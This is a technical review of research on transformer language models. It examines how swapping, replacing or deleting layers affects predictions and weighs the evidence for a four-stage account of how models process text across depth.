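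Garcia's other measurements allow a rough estimate of the damage from swapping in the finished Pythia-1.4B. Half of its neighbouring pairs have a gap of 0.067 or less, and the lowest replacement KL for any neighbouring pair in his main survey was 0.107. If that minimum also holds for the prompts he used here, swapping produces a KL of at least 0.04 nats in half of the pairs, which is low but not negligible. A small gap only means that swapping and replacement do similar damage, which could be large. The lower median gap in the larger model therefore does not by itself show that most of its pairs are closer to interchangeable, as Garcia suggests.

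The averages also depend heavily on one pair at the edge of the network, which has the largest gap in both models. Assuming the averages include all 23 pairs, this pair accounts for about a third of the total in Pythia-410M and a quarter in Pythia-1.4B. Leaving it out lowers the final means to about 0.19 and 0.31, still several times the means at step 0, so the growth isn't confined to the edge.

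The mean at step 1,000 is slightly negative, so the swap must have done more damage than the replacement in at least one pair. This contradicts Garcia's claim elsewhere that this never happened in any pair he tested.

### Small models with two kinds of position encoding

Garcia also trained small models from scratch to test whether rotary position encodings cause swaps and replacements to differ. He had seen the difference in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen3-8B, which use rotary encodings, but not in GPT-2, which uses learned position vectors. Because those models differ in many other ways, he trained pairs that differed only in the encoding.

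Each model in the largest pair had 152 million parameters and 16 layers. Both trained on about 2 billion tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with the same random seed and data order. He then measured swaps and replacements for all 54 pairs of layers up to four apart. The table gives the swap KL divided by the replacement KL, so values below 1 mean the swap does less damage.

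| Distance between the two layers | Learned position vectors, median | Rotary, median | Qwen3-8B, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (neighbours) | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 1.16 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 1.36 | 1.44 | not reported |

Rotary encodings are therefore not necessary for the effect. In both small models, swapping neighbours typically does about half as much damage as replacement, or less. The encoding might still influence the size of the effect, but the difference between 0.56 and 0.35 is weak evidence for this, because each figure for neighbours is a median of 15 pairs in a single trained model.

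Results from these models also count against Garcia's earlier suggestion that rotary encodings make layers harder to exchange. Over all 54 pairs, the mean swap KL was 2.10 nats with rotary encodings and 3.42 with learned position vectors, and the mean replacement KL was 1.00 with rotary encodings and 2.58 with learned vectors. If the encoding explained why Pythia is less robust than GPT-2, the rotary model should have had the higher KL.

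Averages of 2 to 3 nats also represent substantial damage, though they include pairs of layers up to four apart. For neighbours alone, Garcia reports a replacement KL of about 1.0 nats with rotary encodings and 2.6 with learned vectors, but no swap KL. The ratio of 0.35 therefore shows that a typical neighbouring swap does less damage than the matching replacement, but not that damage is low and flat across the interior layers of these small models, as it is in larger ones.

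Part of the rise with distance comes from the number of layer pairs whose order a swap reverses. Swapping two layers that are $g$ places apart reverses $2g - 1$ pairs, because both layers also change order relative to every layer between them. Swapping neighbours reverses one pair, and swapping layers four apart reverses seven. Replacement overwrites only one layer at any distance, so the ratio would tend to rise with distance even if every pair of layers responded to each other equally strongly. Garcia accurately describes distance as the primary factor in how far the two tests disagree, but this may be only weak evidence about the layers themselves.

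Garcia also tested the role of rotary encodings by switching off the rotations in the trained Qwen3-8B and repeating the swap and replacement tests on 12 neighbouring pairs. The mean ratio of swap KL to replacement KL fell from 0.304 to 0.259, and the difference between the two tests grew in 10 of the 12 pairs. Garcia gives a p-value below 0.01 for this count, but a sign test gives about 0.02 one-sided and 0.04 two-sided. The results suggest that the rotations don't have to be active for swaps to do less damage than replacements. However, switching them off moved the model's predictions by 2.50 nats on average, so the comparison was made in a badly damaged model. Layers trained with rotary encodings may also still reflect their influence after the rotations are switched off. The models trained from scratch are the better test because they cover the whole of training.

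Their weakness is that they used only 2 billion training tokens, or 13 per parameter. That is roughly two-thirds of the amount recommended by Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 study of training budgets, which is usually read as calling for about 20 tokens per parameter. Garcia mistakenly describes it as 13 times the recommended amount. Pythia-1.4B trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter. WikiText-103 contains only about 100 million words, so Garcia's models also trained on the same articles well over ten times.

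In his shorter runs, swaps became more damaging relative to replacement as training went on, which complicates the idea that training steadily separates the two tests. In two 24-layer models with about 100 million parameters each, the ratio of swap KL to replacement KL, averaged over pairs, rose between steps 5,000 and 30,000, from 0.38 to 0.83 with learned position vectors and from 0.46 to 0.68 with rotary encodings. The ratio can rise while the gap in nats widens, as the gap did in Pythia. For example, if the swap KL goes from 0.02 to 0.80 and the replacement KL from 0.05 to 1.00, the ratio doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 and the gap grows from 0.03 to 0.20.

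After 10,000 steps, the encoding made little difference at any depth, but the mean ratio fell from 1.37 in models with 6 layers to 1.01 with 12 and 0.60 with 24. These models had the same width, so the deeper ones also had more parameters.

### Deletion damage over the course of training

Researchers have recorded damage at each depth during training more fully for layer deletion than for adjacent swaps. In *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) deleted one interior layer at a time and did not swap any. Their curves are still relevant here because we can ask of any damage curve whether its shape lasts through training and what makes it rise or fall.

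The training experiments used three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, along with SmolLM2 1.7B from Hugging Face and Pythia 1.4B. Each model had five checkpoints, at roughly 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training stage studied. The experiments left out the first and last layers and measured the share of 4,608 predictions whose top token changed. All five models were tested on general prose, and three were also tested on mathematics and code, which makes 11 combinations of model and text.

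The ranking of layers by damage was fairly stable during training. The median rank correlation was 0.906 between neighbouring checkpoints, and fell to 0.831, 0.730 and 0.675 for checkpoints two, three and four places apart. The 11 correlations between the first and last checkpoints ranged from 0.380 to 0.785. A layer among the most important at 10% of training will probably still be important at the end, though its rank may change a good deal. Some of these changes in rank could be noise, because interior layers often differ by little more than the standard error, which is about 0.6 percentage points when a quarter of predictions change.

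The amount of damage was less stable than the order. Averaged over layers, deletion damage rose in eight of the 11 combinations and fell in the three that involve OLMo-2 7B. The 20% of layers that changed most accounted for a median 65.5% of the total change, and in nine combinations the first third of the measured layers changed more than the middle or last third. Within a model, mostly the same layers changed on prose, mathematics and code (median correlation 0.954), so the changes don't just reflect the choice of text.

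Tao and colleagues then asked why damage had risen in Pythia-160M, for which they had six separate training runs. Between steps 14,000 and 143,000, the share of predictions that deleting a layer changed rose from 29.0% to 36.9%, with an increase in every run. To test whether the rest of the model had become more sensitive to a missing layer, they measured two things separately.

The first was the size of the disturbance, defined as the ratio of the missing update to the residual stream leaving the layer. It grew by half, from 0.395 to 0.593.

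The second factor was how strongly the model responds to a disturbance of fixed size. For each token and layer, they took the smaller of the two checkpoints' ratios and scaled both checkpoints' missing updates to that size, or to a quarter, half or three-quarters of it. They measured the effect on the predictions with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL but compares two distributions with their average and can't exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Averaged over the four sizes, the divergence fell from 0.0290 to 0.0264, about 9%. Deleting a layer did more damage at the end of training because the layers' updates were larger, even though the model had become slightly less sensitive to a disturbance of a given size. The result depended on the size and direction of the disturbance, and the two factors were balanced differently in OLMo-2 7B.

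A high point on a damage curve can therefore mean that the layers there make large updates or that the rest of the model responds strongly to a small error, and the curve alone can't distinguish these causes. The same ambiguity affects comparisons between two depths in one model and between two checkpoints. Damage from a swap also depends on how strongly the two neighbouring layers respond to each other. Measuring the error in the residual stream directly after the swapped pair can reduce the ambiguity.

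The growth of the updates in Pythia-160M also suggests why Garcia's gap between replacement and swap damage widened. Replacement error is first order in the size of the updates and swap error is second order, so larger updates would raise both kinds of damage, with replacement damage rising much faster at first. If this explanation is right, swap damage also rose during Pythia's training. The evidence is indirect because Pythia-160M is smaller than the two Pythia models Garcia followed. Its updates, at 40% to 60% of the stream, are also too large for the small-update theory to be reliable.

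### Growing a model by copying its middle layers

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) compared conventionally trained models with models that gained layers during training. The "curse of depth" is the finding that layers in the second half of a conventional model contribute much less to its output than layers in the first half.

The experiments used models of two sizes, both with the architecture of Hugging Face's first SmolLM family. The 1.7B model has 24 layers and was trained on 400 billion tokens, and the 360M model has 32 layers and was trained on 200 billion. A grown model starts with four layers. After some training, the procedure copies four layers from the middle, inserts the copies next to the originals and continues training, so that the copies and originals can become different. It repeats these steps until the model reaches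 full depth.

They used two versions of the procedure, an existing one called MIDAS and their own variation, LIDAS. MIDAS divides the model into blocks of four and copies the middle block, or the earlier of the two middle blocks if their number is even. LIDAS copies the four layers around the exact centre. The difference shows when a model grows from 8 layers to 12:

- MIDAS turns 1-2-3-4-5-6-7-8 into 1-2-3-4-1-2-3-4-5-6-7-8.
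- LIDAS turns it into 1-2-3-4-5-6-3-4-5-6-7-8.

The 1.7B model grows in six stages that take 170,000 steps in total, with lengths in the ratio 1:2:3:4:5:6. The learning rate then falls over a final 30,000 steps. All 24 layers therefore train together for only about 79,000 of the 200,000 steps. Because the model is shallow for much of its training, growing it takes about 77% of the computation of conventional training.

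### Swapping single layers and groups of layers

Kapl and colleagues swapped two neighbouring groups of 1, 2, 4 or 8 layers and kept the order within each group. With groups of two, 1-2-3-4-5-6 might become 1-4-5-2-3-6. They measured accuracy on LAMBADA and on a task in which the model reads a list of assignments, such as o=23 and k=3, and must give the value of one variable. The prompt for the variable task includes five worked examples, and chance accuracy is 20%.

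| Accuracy before any swap (%) | LAMBADA, 1.7B | Variables, 1.7B | LAMBADA, 360M | Variables, 360M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 50.1 | 48.8 | 43.4 | 42.7 |
| MIDAS | 50.8 | 62.0 | 43.3 | 40.1 |
| LIDAS | 51.4 | 68.8 | 44.0 | 46.0 |

They plot the accuracy after each swap against depth and describe the curves in words, without a table of values. For the 1.7B models, the pattern by group size was:

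| Layers in each group | Conventional model | Grown models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little loss, except at the input | Little loss, except at the input |
| 2 | Accuracy starts to fall quickly | Relatively small loss |
| 4 | Larger loss | Relatively small loss |
| 8, in the middle | Falls to chance | Stays above chance |

The single-swap results agree with the survey by Lad and colleagues for the first layers and the interior. Lad and colleagues also found severe damage at the output end in Pythia and, on benchmarks, in most newer models, but Kapl and colleagues don't mention this.

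Accuracy fell further on the variable task than on LAMBADA, but LAMBADA gives the cleaner comparison between the 1.7B models because all three start within 1.4 points of one another. On the variable task, the conventional model starts 29 points above chance and the MIDAS model 42, so an equal loss in points leaves the conventional model closer to chance. The grown models' advantage was especially clear on LAMBADA, so their better starting scores on the variable task can't explain it.

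The grown 360M models also tolerated group swaps better than the conventional one. This helps confirm the result because the 360M models have a different number of layers and a different attention design. Kapl and colleagues retrained them with a second random seed and found similar benchmark scores, but they report no swaps for the retrained copies.

The conventional and grown models respond to single swaps in much the same way, although they use their layers differently. On the variable task, Kapl and colleagues read predictions from intermediate layers of the 1.7B models through small trained adapters. The conventional model was near its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Yet single swaps among the later layers did little harm in either case. So here too, low swap damage is poor evidence that a layer contributes little.

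### Why tolerance of single swaps doesn't extend to groups

Swapping two adjacent groups of $k$ layers reverses the order of $k^2$ pairs of layers, so swapping two groups of four in GPT-2 XL would reverse 16 pairs. A sequence of $k^2$ adjacent swaps produces the same rearrangement. A single-swap experiment tests each of these swaps in an otherwise intact model, but in a group swap, every swap after the first is made in a model that earlier swaps have already reordered.

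Even without any such interaction, each reversed pair contributes, to leading order, its own cross-terms to the error in the residual stream. If these contributions have equal size and unrelated directions, the total error grows in proportion to $k$ and the KL in proportion to $k^2$. The last column of the table assumes that a single swap produces a KL of 0.02 nats.

| Layers in each group | Share of a 24-layer model that moves | Pairs reversed | Kendall's tau | Estimated KL (nats) |
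|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1 | 0.993 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 17% | 4 | 0.971 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 33% | 16 | 0.884 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 67% | 64 | 0.536 | 1.28 |

If the contributions all pointed in the same direction, the KL would grow with $k^4$ instead and would already reach about 5 nats for groups of four. Small errors that are harmless individually are therefore enough to produce the conventional model's collapse under larger swaps.

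The way the grown models were built partly explains why they hold up under swaps. Both growth procedures copy four consecutive layers and place the copies directly after them. If the four original layers are a, b, c and d, the finished model still follows the pattern a-b-c-d-a-b-c-d throughout. Swapping two groups of four or eight layers therefore puts each layer where another layer descended from the same original used to be.

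Measurements of the finished models suggest that the layers keep some of this likeness. The feed-forward weights of different blocks resemble one another in the grown models, whereas their similarity is close to zero in the conventional model. In each middle block of the grown models, the attention update is smallest relative to the residual stream in the first layer and largest in the last. Ancestry can't be the whole explanation, though, because the grown models also tolerate swaps of two-layer groups, which put a and b where c and d belong.

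Kapl and colleagues conclude that the order of layers inside a block matters less than the presence of the block as a unit. Their group swaps can't support this, because a swap keeps the order within each group intact, and another of their experiments contradicts it. Reversing the order of four consecutive layers reverses only six pairs, while swapping two groups of four reverses sixteen, yet the grown models lost far more accuracy from the first change. The loss was greatest when the four layers straddled two blocks. So the number of reversed pairs doesn't determine the damage in these models, and the specific order of the layers matters a great deal.

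The group swaps also don't show whether neighbouring blocks in a grown model perform the same computation or different, independent ones. Overwriting one block with a copy of its neighbour would help distinguish these cases. This should do little damage if the blocks are near-duplicates, and much more if each makes a large contribution of its own.

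## Measurements inside the model and where stage boundaries lie

Lad and colleagues treat the shape of the damage curve as their first sign that a language model works in stages. The curve alone suggests at most three parts: a fragile start, a robust interior and, in most model families, a fragile end. Their hypothesis has four stages, and they base the boundary about halfway through the model on other measurements.

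### The four stages

| Stage | Proposed work | Rough location | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines nearby tokens into representations of words and names | First layers | Severe damage from intervening on the first layer; early attention to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Refines features of the word and the task in their context | Up to about the middle | Word senses become easier to read from the residual stream |
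| Prediction ensembling | Turns those features into candidates for the next token, with many neurons contributing to each | From about the middle | Neurons that raise particular tokens; intermediate predictions approach the final one |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features that are no longer useful and lowers unlikely tokens | Last few layers | Neurons that lower particular tokens; falling entropy |

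Under this hypothesis, in a sentence that mentions New York, for example, the first layers would combine "New" and "York" so that the stream at the second token represents the city. The next layers would add what matters about the city in this sentence. Later neurons would start to raise the logits of plausible continuations such as "City" or "Times", and the last layers would lower the logits of the ones that don't fit.

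Lad and colleagues have softened their claim over time. The 2024 abstract called the four stages "universal" and described a phase transition at the start of the model's second half. The abstract of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* contains neither phrase, and it ends by offering "a hypothesis", where a preprint of the revision offered "a framework". It also renames the fourth stage "residual calibration", which is a weaker claim than sharpening because calibration can lower a model's confidence as well as raise it.

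The retreat is partly a matter of wording, since the 2024 abstract already used the word "hypothesize" about the stages, and the preprint's conclusion still describes inference as "an ordered composition of specialized computational regimes".

### What a swap curve should show

If each stage needs the finished output of the one before, swaps across a stage boundary should do the most damage, because they run the first layer of the new stage before the last layer of the old one. Four stages have three boundaries, so the curve of damage against depth should have three narrow peaks.

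Suppose instead that every layer makes a small correction to the residual stream, and that the kind of correction changes slowly with depth. The damage from a swap then depends on the relative sizes of the two layers' updates and on how strongly each layer responds to the other's update. The damage curve should be smooth wherever those quantities vary smoothly with depth.

The observed curves are high at the first pair and usually at the last, and Lad and colleagues describe no peak between them. The lack of a middle peak seems to favor gradual refinement, and the high ends don't fit the stage view very well either. If detokenization and sharpening each take several layers, the first and last pairs lie inside those stages, and the peaks should come a few layers in from each end. The ends of the curve would mark stage boundaries only if the first and last stages were each about one layer long.

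The missing middle peak is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose ten layers contribute equally to feature engineering. Swapping the last of them with the first layer of the next stage hides only a tenth of their work from that layer, and every later layer still receives all of it. KL grows with the square of a small error, so if hiding all the features from that layer raised KL by 1 nat, hiding a tenth of them would raise it by about 0.01 nats, which is too little to see on most damage curves. Adjacent swaps can detect a boundary where a layer depends on the layer just before it, but they can barely detect one between two long stages. Swapping larger groups would disturb more of a stage, though the group swaps so far were not designed to locate boundaries.

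A peak in damage would not be enough to establish a stage boundary, because a single unusual layer can also produce one. An unusual layer would raise the damage for two swaps, one with the layer before it and one with the layer after it, whereas a boundary between two otherwise uniform stages should raise it for only one. Telling these cases apart requires the damage for each neighbouring pair, which a smoothed curve would hide.

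### Reading predictions from intermediate layers

The logit lens is a way to read a prediction from the middle of a model. It takes the residual stream $x_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ and applies the final normalisation $N$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ straight away:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,N(x_\ell)\big).$$

The prediction $p_\ell$ is what the model would output if we deleted every layer after $\ell$. Comparing it with the final prediction shows how much of the model's computation is already in a form the unembedding can decode.

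Lad and colleagues find that these intermediate predictions get little closer to the final prediction in the first half of the model and approach it in the second half, while their entropy generally falls. They take this as evidence that the model shifts from building features to making predictions.

However, an intermediate prediction may be poor either because the residual stream lacks the information or because it holds the information in a form that the unembedding can't decode until later layers convert it. The tuned lens reduces the second problem by applying a fitted linear correction for each layer before the unembedding. With the plain logit lens, a change halfway through the model could mean that the model starts to predict there, or only that it starts to represent its prediction in a form the unembedding can decode.

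The softmax can also make steady progress look like a sudden transition. Suppose that each of 24 layers raises the right token's logit by 1, while the logits of 50,000 other tokens stay at 0. The right token's probability after $\ell$ layers is then

$$\frac{e^{\ell}}{e^{\ell} + 50{,}000}.$$

| Layers run | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.8% |
| 9 | 14% |
| 11 | 54% |
| 13 | 90% |
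| 15 | 98% |

Every layer in this example does the same thing, yet most of the visible change in probability happens between layers 9 and 13. Judging by probabilities, a reader would place a stage boundary almost exactly in the middle of the model. The right token's lead in logits would follow a straight line, so a plot of that lead is better for finding a real change.

### Neurons that raise or lower particular tokens

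The next piece of evidence comes from the weights. When an MLP neuron is active, it adds a multiple of its output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. Each entry of the product $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ gives the neuron's direct effect on the logit of one vocabulary token, ignoring the final normalisation.

Most neurons slightly raise the scores of many tokens and slightly lower those of many others. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a small set of tokens, so the distribution of its effects on token scores has a long positive tail, while a suppression neuron's has a long negative tail. Skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, distinguishes the two. If a neuron raises the scores of 50 out of 50,000 tokens by the same amount and doesn't change the rest, the skewness is about +32. Reversing the sign of the neuron's output vector changes the skewness to about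 −32.

In one example from the survey, Lad and colleagues ranked neurons by how differently they affect tokens that end in "-ing" and tokens that don't. The top 36 include some neurons that promote "-ing" tokens and some that suppress them. A model can therefore combine many contributions for and against a group of tokens into one prediction, which is the reason for the word "ensembling".

Prediction neurons begin to appear around the middle of the model and are most common at about 85% of its depth. The number of suppression neurons then rises sharply, and they outnumber prediction neurons in the last few layers. This is the clearest evidence that late layers differ in kind from early ones, but the increase in prediction neurons is spread over a third of the model, so it doesn't mark a boundary. In a 24-layer model, that increase would run from about layer 12 to layer 20, and where stage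 3 begins depends on how many prediction neurons one requires.

The definition also favours late layers. It counts only a neuron's direct effect on the logits, whereas a neuron in layer 5 can also influence the prediction through every later layer that reads its output. Such a neuron may matter a great deal for predicting "-ing" even if its output vector doesn't resemble the unembedding. The rising count shows that later neurons write more directly to the vocabulary, but earlier neurons may still contribute to prediction.

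Direct writing to the logits may explain why late swaps can be harmless. If two layers mostly raise the logits of certain tokens and hardly depend on each other's output, their sum is nearly the same in either order. Garcia found the least damaging swap at 83% of the depth in Pythia-1.4B and 81% in Llama-3.1-8B, close to where Lad and colleagues find the most prediction neurons. This match suggests a connection, but nobody has tested whether the pairs with more prediction neurons tolerate swapping best within one model.

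To study the fourth stage, Lad and colleagues took a block of five consecutive layers and ran each layer twice in a row. When the block was in the second half of a model, the entropy of the final prediction consistently fell below the intact model's. Repeating layers at around 80 to 90% of the depth also improved some benchmark scores.

The lower entropy is consistent with sharpening, but the effect covers the whole second half, so it doesn't isolate a separate last stage. It also doesn't require suppression neurons, because the gaps between logits grow if the repeated layers just add more of the update that already favours the leading tokens. For example, multiplying all the logits by 1.2 changes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.76, 0.17 and 0.07. The entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.70 nats without any mechanism that targets unlikely tokens.

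### Word senses and similar representations

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to find out what information is easy to read from them. Lad and colleagues trained probes on Word-in-Context, a dataset of sentence pairs that share a word, to predict whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in a sentence about a river and one about a loan.

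In every model family and size tested, probe accuracy rises gradually, peaks around the middle layers and then declines. This supports the idea that the first half of the model builds up meaning in context and the second half does something else. But the peak doesn't establish a boundary between stages, since any smooth curve that rises and then falls has a maximum. Accuracy may decline because word senses become harder for a small classifier to pick out as the residual stream fills with information about the next token, even if the model still retains them.

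Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole representations of two layers. It measures how similar the vectors for every pair of inputs are within each layer, then compares these similarities between the two layers. A score of 1 means both layers arrange the inputs in the same way. Lad and colleagues computed CKA between layers from the last token's representation in texts of up to 512 tokens from the Pile. In a map of all layer pairs, a run of layers with high mutual scores appears as a block.

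Some of that structure would appear without any stages, because the residual stream accumulates. In the earlier example, where the embedding and all updates have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the cosine similarity between the streams after layers $m$ and $n$, with $m < n$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+1}{n+1}}.$$

The similarity between the representations after layers 4 and 8 is 0.75, and between those after layers 20 and 24 it is 0.92. The later layers therefore look like a tighter group, even though every layer in the example contributes an equal amount of new information. A CKA block is evidence for a boundary only if its edge is sharper than this gradual change.

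Layers with similar representations also aren't necessarily interchangeable or dispensable. When Garcia used CKA to choose one layer to delete from Qwen3-8B, he got layer 7, and deleting it raised perplexity by 9.6%. Deleting layer 17, which he chose using his swap scores, raised perplexity by 2.5%.

### What happens to a layer's output when the layer moves

All of these measurements come from models whose layers run in the normal order or, in one case, run twice. Lad and colleagues made only one set of internal measurements on swapped models. They compared the outputs of attention and the MLP separately in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, which have nearly the same number of parameters but 24 and 48 layers.

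Let $A$ and $B$ again be two neighbouring components of the same type, with $x$ the stream entering the pair. In the intact model they produce $a = A(x)$ and $b = B(x+a)$. (This leaves out the other component in each layer, which also changes the stream.) In the swapped model, $B$ runs first and produces $b' = B(x)$, and $A$ then produces $a' = A(x+b')$. Lad and colleagues use cosine similarity for three comparisons, here written for the layer that moves earlier:

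- *Self-similarity*, $\cos(b', b)$, compares the layer's output in its new position with its own output in the old one.
- *Index similarity*, $\cos(b', a)$, compares it with the former output of the layer whose place it took.
- *Adjacent similarity*, $\cos(a, b)$, compares the two neighbours in the intact model and serves as the baseline.

Self-similarity is directly relevant to the theory of swaps because $b - b'$ is $B$'s response to $A$, which is the first of the two cross-terms. Comparing $a'$ with $a$ in the same way covers the second.

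Lad and colleagues report high self-similarity for all components and conclude that a component's position does not greatly affect what it writes. How well this conclusion holds depends on how high the similarity is. If $b$ and $b'$ have equal length, they differ by 45% of that length at a cosine of 0.9 and by 14% at 0.99. Cosine similarity also ignores changes in length, so a layer's output could double in length in its new position and the similarity would still be 1.

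About halfway through both models the measures change markedly. Index similarity drops sharply, and the moved layer's output becomes closer to orthogonal to its neighbours'. Lad and colleagues interpret this as the boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling, where layers stop refining the same features and become more specialised. But the details depend on the component and the model:

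| Component | What they report |
|---|---|
| MLP, feature-engineering region, both models | Index similarity is above both self-similarity and adjacent similarity, more clearly in Pythia |
| MLP, prediction-ensembling region, both models | Self-similarity stays high while the other measures approach zero |
| Attention, second half, Pythia 1.4B | Measures approach zero, and self-similarity falls |
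| Attention, second half, GPT-2 XL | Self-similarity and index similarity are high |

The MLPs behave consistently across the two models, but attention becomes more specialised in the second half of Pythia and more redundant in the second half of GPT-2 XL. The general statement that index similarity falls halfway through the model therefore can't describe GPT-2 XL's attention. If both models have the same stage boundary, their attention layers change in opposite ways after it.

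The first-half MLP result is the most interesting because only a swap could have produced it. Suppose that layer $A$ adds a feature $u$ if it is missing, and layer $B$ adds whichever is missing of $u$ and a second feature $v$, which is at right angles to $u$ and half as long. In the normal order, $A$ adds $u$ and $B$ adds only $v$. In the swapped order, $B$ adds both and $A$ adds nothing, so the final stream is the same and the swap does no damage. Index similarity is 0.89, self-similarity is 0.45 and adjacent similarity is 0. Lad and colleagues also report higher index similarity than self-similarity.

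In this example each layer responds strongly to the other, and the two cross-terms cancel. Running the layers in parallel would add $u$ twice and cause an error as long as $u$. So layers that refine the same features can tolerate swapping for a different reason from layers that don't respond to each other. Real MLPs must overlap less than these, since Lad and colleagues also describe the MLPs' self-similarity as high. They don't report results from running the same pairs in parallel, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

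The swap contributes much less to the second-half result. When self-similarity is close to 1, the moved layer writes nearly the same update as it does in the intact model, so index similarity has to be close to adjacent similarity. For example, if self-similarity is 0.95 and neighbouring updates are at right angles, the index similarity for any one token can't exceed 0.31. The shift in the MLPs therefore mostly reflects the intact model, where neighbouring updates point in less similar directions after the midpoint.

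That helps to explain why the boundary doesn't appear on the damage curve. Dissimilar updates make it damaging to replace one layer with another, but not to swap the two, provided each layer's update stays the same in its new position. Garcia's results for Pythia-1.4B fit this. The least damaging replacement is near the middle, while the least damaging swap is much later, where the MLPs are more specialised but still largely unaffected by being moved.

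The attention results may also help explain why swapping the last pair of layers leaves GPT-2 models' predictions mostly unchanged but makes Pythia models fail. Late attention layers in GPT-2 XL produce similar outputs and continue to do so after a swap, whereas those in Pythia 1.4B become more sensitive to their position. Lad and colleagues again suggest GPT-2's larger number of layers and its use of dropout as explanations. A comparison of two models can't separate these explanations. Including GPT-2 Medium would have helped because it has as many layers as Pythia 1.4B.

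### Boundaries in the replacement maps

Garcia measured replacement damage for all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium, which shows which layers can replace which. He describes three blocks, numbering the layers from 0: 0–2, 3–12 and 13–23. The second border falls after 13 of 24 layers, or 54% of the depth, close to where Lad and colleagues place their middle boundary. Garcia found this border using a different intervention and without looking for four stages.

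The map doesn't support a sharp boundary there, though. Of the 23 neighbouring pairs, 22 have a replacement KL below 0.10 nats, including both pairs that straddle a border. Layers 12 and 14, on opposite sides of the second border, are below 0.05. So are 14 and 15, 15 and 16, and 16 and 17, so a chain of very similar layers runs from the middle block well into the last one. The middle block contains only 45 pairs, so at least 53 of the 98 pairs below 0.10 include a layer outside it.

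Layers 0 and 1 are the only neighbouring pair above 0.10 nats, at 2.60, and both are inside the first block. Layer 0 differs from layer 1 far more than layer 2 differs from layer 3, which is across the block's border. As on the damage curve, the clearest break comes after the first layer, not at the end of a group of early layers.

Garcia also replaced individual attention heads, the units within an attention layer that compute separate sets of weights. For layers 12 and 14, which are on opposite sides of the border, the average KL from replacing one head was 0.0017 nats. This too was similar to the averages for four pairs that lie within a single block, which were between 0.0010 and 0.0023.

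A gradual change across layers could produce the same map. If layers become less alike the further apart they are, nearby layers form a band of low values along the diagonal. Where the change with depth is slower, the band widens and can look like a block. A real boundary would make close neighbours on opposite sides less alike than distant layers on the same side. GPT-2 Medium doesn't show this at its middle border.

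In GPT-2 XL, replacement damage spikes at layer 13 of 48, where the KL reaches 0.832 nats, and Garcia describes two groups of similar layers, one on either side. This break is much clearer than the one in GPT-2 Medium, but it comes at 27% of the depth, whereas Lad and colleagues see the cosine measures change about halfway through the model, around layer 24. Of the model's 47 neighbouring pairs, 42 are below 0.10 nats, so at most five can be part of any break, including breaks at the two ends.

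Garcia attributes the spike to one specialised layer, so it might not mark a stage boundary. Overwriting a layer that does something unusual would do a lot of damage even if the layers on both sides did the same kind of work. Swapping layer 13 with each of its neighbours would help test this, but Garcia's survey used only replacement on GPT-2 XL.

Even the break after the first layer varies in size. BLOOM-560M has 24 layers and the same residual stream width as GPT-2 Medium, but its replacement damage at the first pair is roughly 0.1 nats, about 25 times lower. This is evidence against a universal first boundary, at least one that replacement can detect. It is weaker evidence about swaps, because two layers that can replace each other at the start of a model need not be the two that cause the most damage when swapped.

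The norm of a layer's derivatives does change near the middle, but only in Pythia-410M, where it rises from 1.05 at layer 12 to 2.03 at layer 13 and 4.21 at layer 14. In GPT-2 Medium, it barely changes, from 1.00 at layer 12 to 1.02 at layer 13. Even in Pythia, the norm doesn't cleanly mark a stage boundary, because it also jumps to 4.58 at layer 3 and 5.10 at layer 5, and falls back to 1.26 at layer 16.

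### Weaker layers in the second half

Csordás, Manning and Potts provide the strongest evidence for a change halfway through newer models. They found that in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families, layers in the second half contribute much less to the residual stream than those in the first half, with a clear transition between the two. The drop in update size in the middle of Llama 3.1 70B is an example of this pattern.

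Their result fits the location of Lad and colleagues' middle boundary, but it concerns the size of the layers' updates rather than their content. Smaller updates should appear on the damage curve as a step down at the midpoint, which a search for peaks would miss. The late minima in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B are compatible with a step down, but confirming it would require the damage for each adjacent pair of layers in those models.

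Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps from the residual stream of a smaller model to that of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computations over more layers. This supports comparing models by relative depth, as Lad and colleagues do. The break at 27% depth in GPT-2 XL fits this pattern poorly because it has no obvious counterpart in GPT-2 Medium, but the comparison included neither model.

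*Transformer Layers as Painters*, by contrast, divides models into a beginning, a large middle, and an end. The middle layers share a representation space, and there is no boundary halfway through the model.

These descriptions can all be partly right because they concern different properties. The middle layers could all share a representation space while their updates become smaller and more directly tied to the vocabulary with depth. Whether those layers count as one stage or two depends on which property the stages are meant to explain. The four-stage hypothesis would be easier to test if each boundary had one measurable property and a predicted layer where that property should change.

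### Boundaries that differ between tokens

Lad and colleagues acknowledge that their boundaries are approximate and that several stages may occur within one layer. They also say the stages describe aggregate trends and that individual tokens may follow different paths through the model.

Stage boundaries may fall at different layers for different tokens, which affects how to read a damage curve. Predicting the second half of a common name may need little more than the preceding token, while predicting the answer to a question may need information from several sentences earlier. If the model finishes building features at layer 8 for one token and at layer 16 for another, no single pair of layers marks the boundary for both.

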